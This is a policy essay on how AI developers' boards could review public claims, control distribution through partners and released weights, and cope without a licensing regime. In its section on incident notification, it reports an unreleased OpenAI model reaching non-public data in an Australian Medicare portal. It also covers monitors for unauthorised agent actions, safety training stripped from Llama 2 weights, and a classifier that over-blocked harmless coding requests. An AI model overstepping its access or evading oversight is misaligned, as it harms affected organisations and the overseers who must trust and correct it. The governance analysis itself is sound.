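FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has a rule for their ordinary publicity. *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a "retail communication" as written material that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days. A registered principal, who is a qualified supervisor, must approve it before the firm uses it or files it with FINRA. The principal checks that it is fair and balanced and contains no exaggerated or misleading claims. The firm must also file some types of material with FINRA, a few before use and most within ten business days afterwards.

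FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026) reports how many retail communications were noncompliant even though the rule required a principal to approve them before filing. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 172,898 communications that firms had filed after first use and found 10% noncompliant. Of the 4,501 filed before use, 24% were noncompliant. Among these, firms in their first year had a noncompliance rate of 69% and accounted for 889 of the roughly 1,080 failures.

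The figures don't show how many of the failures were serious, or how many bad claims the principals stopped. They also cover only the kinds of material that firms chose to file or had to file. But a new review desk at an AI developer should probably expect a first-year figure closer to 69% than to 10%.

In July 2026 FINRA proposed to end the requirement that a principal approve nearly everything a firm publishes in advance. Posts in a live online discussion were already exempt, and FINRA found it increasingly hard to distinguish them from other posts. With AI, firms can also produce publicity faster than a principal can read it. Under the proposal, firms would decide which material needs advance approval, based on factors such as who wrote it, whether it promotes a product and whether it contains rankings or comparisons. For the rest, they would have to train staff, monitor what they publish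 and follow up on problems. FINRA accepts that investors might sometimes act on a misleading claim before anyone corrects it.

It also holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them. A similar rule for AI developers would make xAI responsible for Grok's posts on X.

### How drug companies check their advertising

Drug companies have three people review their advertisements. A medical reviewer asks whether the studies support the claims, a lawyer looks for legal risk, and a regulatory specialist compares the advertisement with the drug's approved label and checks that it presents the risks fairly. Companies set up this committee because false or misleading promotion of a prescription drug is illegal, though the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require it. They must send the FDA a copy of each promotion when they first use it, but they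 seldom need permission. If the FDA approved a drug early, based on preliminary evidence, they must submit the material in advance.

This system's results are not impressive. In a 2011 study, Korenstein and colleagues checked 83 drug advertisements from medical journals and judged that only 15 followed every FDA guideline. About half broke at least one, and the rest gave too little information to tell. In the early 2020s the FDA's promotion office issued only a handful of enforcement letters a year, despite receiving a huge number of filings. Then, in September 2025, the agency sent thousands of letters about misleading advertising. Requiring companies to file material when they first use it protects people only if someone reads the filings.

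The approved label is worth copying because it gives reviewers a fixed text to check every claim against. A developer's system card could serve the same purpose if the company barred posts from claiming more for a model than the card does, and reviewers could then check a post in minutes.

### Elon Musk's Tesla posts

On August 7, 2018, Elon Musk posted that he was considering taking Tesla private and had "funding secured". The SEC accused him of defrauding investors. According to Insurance Journal (2023), he and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, and he gave up his role as Tesla's chairman. He also agreed to send a Tesla lawyer any post that could contain information material to shareholders before publishing it.

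In February 2019 Musk posted that Tesla would make around 500,000 cars that year. Hours later he said he had meant the annual rate by the year's end. The SEC asked the court to hold him in contempt and said he had not sought approval for a single Tesla post since the policy began. Musk's lawyers argued that the post was not material. In effect, he had been judging for himself whether each post needed a lawyer's approval. The two sides settled that April by replacing "material" with a list of subjects that needed approval, such as production figures and transactions in Tesla shares.

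The list made breaches easier to identify but didn't prevent them. In November 2021 Musk asked his followers whether he should sell 10% of his Tesla stock. Fortune (2023) reported that a judge found he had posted this without approval. Musk tried to end the arrangement, arguing that the SEC was harassing him and that pre-approval violated his right to free speech. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected both arguments in *SEC v. Musk* (2023). It counted only three SEC inquiries into his posts since 2018, including the one that led to the settlement, and held that he had voluntarily given up his right to post on these subjects without internal review. In 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

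The review mostly failed to control Musk. A lawyer may have talked him out of some posts, but the ones that caused trouble went out unchecked. The lawyer worked for a company that Musk ran, and there is no public evidence that Tesla's directors punished him for skipping the review. A board that wants to review its chief executive's posts has to protect the reviewer's job and decide in advance how it will penalize a breach.

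### Two scientific claims

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, called this a dramatic misrepresentation. His site listed a problem as "open" if he himself didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other mathematicians had already published. Weil deleted the post.

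A model that can find a forgotten proof in an old journal is useful, and OpenAI could have said that. Messaging Bloom before posting would have cleared up the misunderstanding. The laws above would probably not have applied, because the claim did not concern catastrophic risk and few people choose a chatbot for its work on Erdős problems.

Anthropic's claim in September 2026 is a harder case because the company took more care over it. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) said Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reported that about 950 agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours and picked out 20 candidates from more than 200,000 genes. One agent noticed a string of repeated DNA beside the gene for a known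 type of enzyme, an arrangement resembling the CRISPR system that scientists use to edit genes.

The company published several caveats. It said that the system's function was unknown. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, it also said that earlier studies had identified the underlying enzyme. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the finding "preliminary" at the UN Security Council that day, though he also said it might be a new way of editing genes. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the paper.

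Days later, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) cited an expert at the University of Copenhagen who said that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work.

This raises doubts about whether the system was new, since the Copenhagen team may have found it first, and about whether Claude found it unaided. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, bases its account on session transcripts, which show Claude examining the DNA and recognising the unusual repeats. The transcripts are decent evidence of what the agents did in those sessions. They can't rule out that the model had learned something relevant beforehand, though the Copenhagen account doesn't prove that it had.

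A reviewer could have asked which laboratories worked on these enzymes and whether the model could have been trained on any of their unpublished research. Anthropic could also have described the sessions but held back the broader claim of discovery until other specialists had read the paper. It would have lost some publicity but no scientific credit, because the paper would carry the same date.

### One benchmark, two scores

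When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it claimed that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores that day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 99.9% using OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task, and 62.7% with the standard set-up used for every company's model.

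Both scores are real. The higher one is a fair measure of how well Astra can do with OpenAI's software around it, which may be what a customer wants to know, but the lower one is the figure to compare with a rival's. "Saturates" is true only of the higher score, and readers can't tell from the word that a lower one exists. A reviewer could have let the claim stand and added a clause giving the lower score and the reason for the gap.

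### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

A company can also mislead the public by publishing a safety framework and then not following it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release broke SB 53. The group said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against a High model acting against its developer's wishes, for example by deceiving people or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released this model without them.

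OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both High cyber capability and the ability to work independently for long periods, and that its tests suggested this model lacked that ability. It told Fortune it was confident that it complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's interpretation may be a sensible policy, but outsiders could not have relied on it before the release because the published text didn't make it clear. SB 53 lets a developer change its framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days, so OpenAI could have corrected the wording first. Its reply also carries some risk, because the ban covers statements about whether the company followed its framework. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI would need to show that its confidence was reasonable.

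A board can remedy this by having someone outside the product team check the framework's wording before each major release and mark every requirement as met, not met or unclear. The company must publicly resolve anything unclear before the launch.

### Eighty-four days

On June 18, 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model gained access to non-public statistics in a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI found out in August but didn't tell the government until September 10, when it emailed a publicly available address. OpenAI said the model had not accessed any personal health records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month.

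Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on October 6. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as explaining that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. He said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even when it had only partial information. He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

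OpenAI's wish to get its facts straight left Services Australia, which runs Medicare, unable to look for damage or close the gap, though the same caution would be right when announcing a mathematical discovery. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover what its model had done, a monitoring problem that rules about statements can't fix. It then took another 10 to 40 days to send the email, and a board can set a limit on that delay.

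The company has since promised to notify affected parties immediately. By October it had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. It was also spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search its records for more incidents.

### What needs approval, and what doesn't

A board could divide the company's statements by subject, as the amended Tesla settlement did, so that nobody has to decide whether their own post is important.

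| Statement | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| System cards, safety frameworks, and claims that a model is safe or an incident is over | Approval before publication | Risk officer and a lawyer, within two working days |
| Claims of a discovery, a record or a win over a rival's model | Approval before publication | A scientist from outside the team, plus an outside specialist for a discovery; one working day if possible |
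| Finances, fundraising and forecasts that could affect the share price | Approval before publication | Disclosure committee or general counsel |
| Routine product posts, talks and interviews | Sampling afterwards | A claims reviewer, with internal audit checking the reviewer |
| Notice to people affected by an incident | None that can delay it | The person in charge of the response, within 24 hours |
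| Research on risks, personal opinions and criticism of the company | None, apart from a brief check for secrets and dangerous detail | The author, with the security team |

The rules should apply to the chief executive's personal accounts. The board's safety committee should appoint and protect the claims reviewer and receive a monthly list of executives' posts that skipped review. It could also reduce an executive's bonus after a second breach. An executive can't submit a live interview for approval but can agree beforehand on the figures to use.

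For each approved claim, the reviewer keeps a short record of the exact wording, the evidence, the model version and test set-up, and what would make the claim false. In the Erdős case, that would have been an already published solution, and writing it down would have prompted somebody to check for one.

A small random sample of routine posts can detect general carelessness but will usually miss a rare bad post. If one post in ten is misleading, the rate FINRA found in material that firms filed after use, a sample of 30 has about a 96% chance of including at least one misleading post. If the rate is one in a hundred, a sample of 300 is needed for a similar chance. The reviewer should also read the month's most widely seen posts, whatever their subject.

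When a claim turns out to be wrong, the company should post a correction from the same account and pin it there for as long as the original was up. Deleting the original post hides the mistake from new readers but doesn't correct it for people who already believed the claim.

### When review becomes censorship

A company could use its reviewers to suppress bad news. Google added a review of "sensitive topics" to its research approvals in 2020, and Reuters reported that managers told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in one paper. In 2024 OpenAI dropped exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their shares if they criticised the company. The three safety researchers it dismissed in 2026 wrote that their former colleagues were afraid to speak, and a new approval form is unlikely to reassure those colleagues.

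California's SB 53 forbids retaliation against certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the Act to the authorities or to people inside the company with the power to respond. It doesn't protect a researcher who posts the same concern on social media.

The board should limit what reviewers can do to research. They may remove trade secrets, personal data and instructions that would help an attacker, but they may not change the conclusions or the tone, and they must explain each cut in writing. If the reviewers haven't replied within five working days, the author may publish, although a launch should never go ahead because a committee failed to reply. An author who disagrees with the reviewers can appeal to the committee's chair. Each year, internal audit should report how many papers the company delayed or blocked.

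Some warnings are also advertisements, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to release is telling investors that the model is powerful. FINRA's test of whether a communication promotes a product would classify some of these warnings as promotional. The simplest approach is to exempt the research paper from review but review the company's announcement of it. At Anthropic, that would have let Yoon and his colleagues publish as they wished and a reviewer question the word "discovers" in the announcement's headline.

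If a developer sends early notices to 100 organisations on incomplete evidence, some of their security teams will look for intruders who were never there. This usually does less harm than leaving a victim unaware. The notice can state what the developer knows, what it doesn't and when it will write again. It should go to the organisation's security staff, with a phone call to confirm that they have it. The 24 hours should start when an employee first has credible evidence of a breach. If they started when the investigation ended, the company would have a reason to prolong it. The public announcement can wait a few days if publicity would help other attackers, provided that the risk officer, not the communications department, sets the date.

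## How could a board control distribution through partners, platforms and released weights?

A developer that has warned people about a fault still has to stop it, and how much it can do depends on the distribution channel. A board therefore has to decide before release how much control the company can safely give up, because the company can rarely get it back.

### What the developer keeps in each channel

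The table runs from the most retained control to the least.

| Channel | Can the developer see use? | Change safeguards? | Cut off access? | Recall the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own app | Yes | At once | Yes, user by user | Yes |
| Social network under the same owner | Yes, if the two businesses share data | At once | Yes, user by user | Yes, but not posts that people have copied |
| Its own API | Requests, but not the finished product | Its own filters, not customers' prompts | Yes, customer by customer | Yes, though customers' software may break |
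| Cloud reseller | What the contract allows | Often with the reseller's help | Often through the reseller | Yes, with the reseller's help |
| Product built by another company | Requests, but rarely who sent them | Its own filters only | The whole product; single users through the partner | Yes, but the contract may require notice |
| Downloadable weights | No | No, and users can remove them | No | No |

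A social network under the same owner comes second because one company controls both the model and the place where people use it. The company may still choose not to use that control, as Grok's images on X showed.

The same safeguard can also work differently in two channels that the developer runs itself. OpenAI has a monitor that pauses GPT-6 Astra when the model seems to be doing something unauthorised. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but on the API the task stops. Stopping is probably the safer default when nobody is watching, but directors who approve the monitor should know that they are approving both behaviours.

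Cloud resellers are harder to generalise about because so much depends on the contract. With its Fable 5 model, Anthropic began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the safeguards. It acknowledged in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this had real downsides with customers. Some companies buy a model through a cloud provider because they want fewer outsiders to see their data. If the developer can't watch for misuse there, the board should ask whether the cloud provider does.

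### Recalling Fable 5

The best public test of a recall came in June 2026. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9. At 5:21 pm on June 12, it received a US export-control directive to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 from everyone that day. It also withdrew Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards.

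A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model from a huge number of people in an evening, but perhaps only from all of them at once. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A board could ask which groups of users the company can cut off separately, such as those in one country or age group.

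Anthropic restored Fable 5 in stages, first on its own platforms on July 1 and soon after for customers of AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. It added a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that had alarmed the government. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before, and those requests then went to an older model.

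Researchers at Amazon, which resells Anthropic's models, had found the technique. On the day of the directive, Anthropic could name only the report it believed had prompted it. Whatever the two companies had told each other beforehand, a developer should not have to guess what one of its largest resellers has found.

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. It found that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws. Kimi K2.7 comes from Moonshot, a Chinese company that usually publishes its models' weights, and an American order cannot withdraw weights that people have already downloaded.

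### Releases for a chosen few

Developers now reserve some of their most dangerous capabilities for vetted customers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Anthropic's reason, as Willison (2026) summarised it, was that the software industry needed time to prepare. The project began with nearly 50 partners, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that Anthropic had invited about 150 more.

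OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cyber features in a similar way, and planned to widen access for defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It also makes Astra refuse more kinds of requests from accounts the company considers risky. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company that decides who gets access also profits from granting it.

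By November OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and said thousands of security professionals took part in Daybreak, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). OpenAI then offered the model to eligible customers through Amazon's cloud, AWS.

There is nothing improper about this growth, but a board that approved a small trial could find within months that it has become a large business the board was never asked to approve. The approval should therefore state how many organisations may have access, and the board should revisit its decision if that number is exceeded. Directors should also ask how many people each organisation can give access to, since a bank with thousands of engineers counts as one partner.

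Restricted access also depends on keeping the weights on servers that the developer or a trusted partner controls. In 2023 Meta sent the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week, someone had posted them online for anyone to download.

### The Cursor decision

Vetting a partner is of limited use if another company later buys it. Cursor, a popular AI code editor, had worked with OpenAI for nearly four years when Elon Musk's SpaceX bought it for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide future models such as Astra. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI explained that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI said that Twitter had broken a contract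 with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service.

OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of control, and every distribution contract should have such a clause. But the planned cutoff had a large gap. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that programmers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor with their own API keys. Some of the traffic would have moved from a channel with a custom contract to ordinary API accounts.

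The cutoff never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 announced a new agreement that gives the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, access to the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reported that the agreement has stronger protections covering how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* noted that almost nothing is known about these protections. It also repeated TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted more revenue before its stock market listing.

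The protections may be excellent, but outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI resolved a safety problem or a commercial dispute. In September, IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) had said the cutoff turned model access into "a competitive instrument" because it strengthened OpenAI's own Codex. A board should want a written reason before the company cuts off a large partner. If the company later restores access, the risk officer should explain in writing what has changed.

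### How other sectors control the people who sell their products

Since 2018, EU rules have required a firm that creates an investment product to define the product's target market, meaning the kinds of client it suits and any it doesn't. The firm must choose sales channels that fit that market. The banks and brokers that sell the product report to the firm on sales, and the firm checks whether the product is reaching the wrong people. If it is, the firm may have to change the product, stop issuing it or drop the distributor. The firm's management body must have effective control over this process.

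An AI developer would benefit most from having to say who should not use a product. If a companion chatbot's target market excludes children, a toy maker is the wrong partner for it. But a firm can define the market so broadly that it excludes almost nobody. A developer would be tempted to do this with a general-purpose model, so the board should ask for a target market for each product and channel.

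Some medicines are distributed under stricter controls. The FDA can require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS) for a drug whose benefits would not otherwise outweigh its risks. Under some of these programmes, only certified doctors may prescribe the drug and only certified pharmacies may dispense it. For isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, the pharmacy must also get authorisation from a central system for each prescription. The drug company runs the programme and reports to the FDA on how well it works.

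Certifying people is not enough to make them follow the rules. Fast-acting fentanyl medicines can kill patients whose bodies are not used to opioids, so an FDA safety programme (a REMS) required doctors and pharmacies to enrol and learn about this risk. Rollman and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2019) found that between about a third and just over half of the patients who received these drugs were not used to opioids. The FDA later required doctors to document a patient's tolerance with each prescription. A developer that vets a customer once and never examines its requests is relying on the same kind of control as the original programme, which failed to prevent unsafe prescribing.

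Checking every use can also shut out legitimate users. The isotretinoin programme's move to a new website in December 2021 locked out many doctors, pharmacists and patients, and some patients missed treatment.

US bank regulators issued guidance in 2023 on working with other companies. It covers a partnership from planning and background checks, through the contract and monitoring, to its end, and the bank remains responsible for any work it hands over. The guidance recommends keeping a complete inventory of these relationships and negotiating rights to audit partners and be told about incidents. The 2024 collapse of Synapse, which connected financial apps to banks, shows why such oversight matters. Synapse's records of who owned what did not match the banks' records. More than 100,000 customers lost access to their money, and the court-appointed trustee estimated that up to $96 million was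 missing. A developer whose reseller holds the only usage logs could likewise be unable to work out what happened after an incident.

The comparison with banks is imperfect because guidance for banks mainly concerns suppliers, which a bank can replace. Anthropic could hardly threaten to leave Amazon, which invests in it, supplies much of its computing and resells its models.

### A register and a contract

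The board needs a register of channels that is short enough to read. For the email assistant whose filter was missing from the API, it might have looked like this:

| Channel | Intended users | Filter for hidden instructions | Who watches for misuse | Time to cut off in the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | Adults | Yes | Developer | 10 minutes |
| API | Businesses that add their own filter | No | Developer, from requests only | 1 hour |
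| Cloud reseller | Same as API | No | Reseller, unconfirmed | Not tested |
| Weights of the smaller model | Anyone | No | Nobody | Impossible |

A director can ask about the second row without understanding the filter. The register should also name the person responsible for each channel, and internal audit should look for channels missing from it.

Each partner's contract then needs some minimum terms that sales staff cannot trade away:

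- The partner keeps the agreed safeguards on, requires the same of its own customers, and waits for any joint review before launching. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India skipped such a review.
- It tells the developer within 24 hours if it learns of serious harm or a way round the safeguards, even if the facts are incomplete.
- The developer, or an auditor acceptable to both, may inspect logs and test the product as an ordinary user would.
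- The developer may suspend access immediately for safety reasons, but must give longer notice to end the contract for other reasons.

The last term matters because notice periods are designed for commercial disputes. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the most its contract provided for. In the earlier calculation, a faulty update produced about 170 dangerous replies a day at full release, so a partner serving a tenth of those users would deliver about 1,300 in 76 days.

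The contract should require partners to take part in the withdrawal drills. A drill should also check for ways around the cutoff, such as personal API keys in Cursor. If a large cloud company refuses one of these terms, the board should hear which one and can then decide to keep the riskiest models off that cloud.

### A separate vote on weights

The board's reserved list already includes publishing weights. The board should vote on this separately from any approval of the hosted model, because none of the controls above will work once the weights are public. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026. Safety training offers little protection after such a release. Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. Licences are also hard to enforce. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to China's army had adapted a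 Llama model, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

Before a developer releases a model's weights, the committee should judge what an attacker could turn the model into. OpenAI tested this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025. Its staff trained the larger model to be as capable as they could in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's High threshold. This is the right kind of test, but it can't account for better training methods invented later, when people will still have the weights. The committee should therefore insist on a wider margin of safety than it would for a hosted model. It could also require the developer to offer the model through its own API for a few months first, so that the company sees how people misuse the model while it can still withdraw it.

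### Who loses from tight control?

Tight control favours large firms. JPMorgan Chase, named as a customer in OpenAI's announcement with AWS, can easily pass vetting, but a volunteer who maintains free software may not. Attackers can avoid vetting by using other models. The Vanguard USA cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

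OpenAI has tried to answer part of this complaint. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. OpenAI's separate offer on AWS gives eligible customers $50,000 each in credits, up to a total of $25 million, enough for 500 customers. These subsidies don't help researchers whom the company considers ineligible.

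Restrictions on access also hinder independent research. Scientists who study a model's internal workings generally need its weights, and people who test hosted models for flaws risk losing their accounts. Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers promise not to suspend or sue researchers who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. A board could adopt that policy with little downside.

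Companies can also use safety restrictions against competitors. Some drug companies cited REMS programmes when they refused to sell generic manufacturers the samples they needed for testing. In 2019 Congress gave those manufacturers a right to sue. An AI developer faces a similar temptation when it decides whether a rival coding tool is safe enough to receive its models.

These objections are persuasive when people can already download an equally dangerous model, because the restrictions then mostly burden honest users. They are much weaker for a model as good at hacking as Astra, because even a few months of restricted access gives defenders time to fix some of the flaws it can find. The board could reserve some of the restricted places for independent researchers and small defenders, have someone outside the sales department choose the recipients, and let rejected applicants appeal to the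 risk officer.

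## What is missing when a developer needs no licence?

A developer's board can insist on its own vote before the company releases model weights, but nobody outside the company has to approve the release. In a licensed industry, such as banking, medicines, aviation or nuclear power, a company needs a regulator's permission to operate or sell a product, and the regulator can withdraw it. Licences exist to protect the public, but they also help directors, who can tell an impatient chief executive that the regulator will say no. At a frontier AI developer, directors who want to delay a launch have to win the argument without a regulator's backing.

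### Six things that come with a licence

The table describes American rules unless it says otherwise.

| | Banks | Drug makers | Airlines | Nuclear operators | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission first | Charter and deposit insurance | Approval of each drug | Operating certificate | Licence for each reactor | None |
| Withdrawal | Regulators can limit growth or close the bank | FDA can withdraw approval after offering a hearing | FAA can suspend or revoke the certificate | Regulator can order a shutdown | No standing power; export controls in one case |
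| Inspectors | Examiners, on site at the largest banks | Visits to factories and trial sites | FAA inspectors | Resident inspectors at each plant | Evaluators the company invites; investigators once a case begins |
| Approval of senior people | Yes in the UK; in the US mainly at troubled banks | No, though the FDA can bar some offenders | Required posts with set qualifications | Licences for control-room operators | None |
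| Agreed measures of harm | Capital ratios and loan losses | Trial outcomes named in advance | Accident rates | Estimated chance of core damage | Each developer's own thresholds |
| Shared incident data | Standard public accounts, but few details of incidents | Public database of side effects | Confidential reports to NASA | Reports to the regulator and an industry body | Some reports to governments; otherwise mostly press accounts |

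When an AI developer's directors ask for another month of tests, every rival gains a month on the company, because none of them needs a licence to release a model. A drug company's rivals have to satisfy the same agency before they can sell a similar drug, even if its directors delay their own drug by asking for another trial.

When a regulator can withdraw permission, a safety problem becomes a commercial one, which a chief executive finds harder to dismiss. Regulators can also restrict permission without withdrawing it entirely. After a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the aircraft at 38 a month until October 2025. Under the cap, executives who wanted more sales needed the same manufacturing fixes as directors who wanted better quality control.

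*Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) describes a nuclear case in which outside pressure of this kind helped to change a company's leadership. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry had set up after the Three Mile Island accident to inspect its own members, then blamed senior management in a scathing report that reached the directors. Soon afterwards the company's president resigned and its chairman retired early. The directors could perhaps have acted sooner, but by then the regulator had closed the plant and they had an expert report that management had not written.

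Bank examiners also give directors evidence that management has not filtered, but a board can ignore them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it collapsed in March 2023, according to the Federal Reserve's own review, and it had spent about eight months of the previous year without a chief risk officer.

Agreed measures stop management from choosing its own definition of success. A drug company names the main outcome before a trial starts, so it can't search the results afterwards for a flattering one. US nuclear operators estimate each reactor's yearly chance of core damage, and a director can compare that estimate with another plant's. A common benchmark is one in 10,000. AI developers set their own thresholds. An agreed measure can still be a poor one. Silicon Valley Bank's capital ratios looked healthy because the rules let it leave out large losses on its bonds.

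Shared incident data lets directors learn from other companies' accidents. NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics since 1976, and the FAA generally does not fine people who report an unintended violation within ten days. Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on press reports. If developers reported every agent that escaped a test, directors at other companies could ask, before any damage occurred, whether their own companies had the same flaw.

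### Approving the people in charge

For an AI developer's board, the most useful part of a licensing system might be the regulator's approval of executives. After the financial crisis and a scandal over rigged interest rates, a UK parliamentary commission found in 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which has covered banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms.

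A bank needs the regulators' approval before it appoints people to certain senior roles, including chief executive, chief risk officer, head of internal audit and chair of the risk committee. It must submit a statement of what each of them is responsible for, and keep a map of who is responsible for what across the bank. If the bank breaks a rule, the regulators can fine or ban the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

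In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers to a new computer system over a weekend, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check that the main supplier was ready. An AI executive who told the board that a reseller's safeguards worked, relying only on the reseller's word, would be making a similar mistake.

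Under such a regime, executives have a personal reason to give the board bad news in writing, because the record helps show that they took reasonable steps. A regulator could ask OpenAI whether its head of research should also be accountable for safety. It could require xAI to name the person responsible for Grok's system prompt.

The evidence that the regime works is weak. In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's supervisory arm, about 95% of the firms surveyed said it had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. Regulators have punished few senior managers under the regime. A fine the size of Abarca's would not worry a well-paid AI executive, though a ban from the industry might.

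The US government has no such power over technology companies, but it can still influence who runs one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia over chief executive Jensen Huang's affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. In its account, Huang resigned on November 12 as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, then returned 11 days later after President Trump lobbied the directors. The directors had only the president's opinion to go on, whereas British regulators would have had to judge Huang against published criteria, and he could have challenged a refusal before a tribunal.

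### What partly takes a licence's place

OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general are the closest any American developer comes to having licence conditions. But the attorneys general had leverage over OpenAI because it was restructuring a charity, and they have no similar leverage over Meta or xAI. Even OpenAI does not need a state official's approval for a launch.

Investors can withhold money, which is a serious threat to companies that need a lot of it. But investors mostly want growth, and in 2023 OpenAI's largest investor sided with the chief executive against the board. Stock exchanges can delist a company that breaks their rules on accounts or independent directors, but they have no rule against releasing an unsafe model.

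An American nuclear operator's insurance premiums depend partly on how the industry's own inspectors rate its plants, so a bad inspection costs it money. By contrast, many insurers have backed away from covering AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources disputed the figure. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to inspect it, but directors can still ask for a quote and learn from what the insurer refuses to cover.

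Large customers can demand evidence too. Banks have to vet their suppliers, and the federal government can set conditions on what it buys. According to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026), mandatory federal clearance of models would probably need a new law unless the government imposed it through its purchasing policies. But customers check what matters to them. A bank will ask whether a model leaks the bank's data, but it has little reason to ask how the consumer version talks to teenagers.

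### Thirty days, if the developer agrees

Instead of requiring a licence, the federal government offers a voluntary test before release. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before launch. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count. EY notes that an earlier draft allowed 90 days, and that the order creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The Commerce Department had already made voluntary testing agreements with several developers in May.

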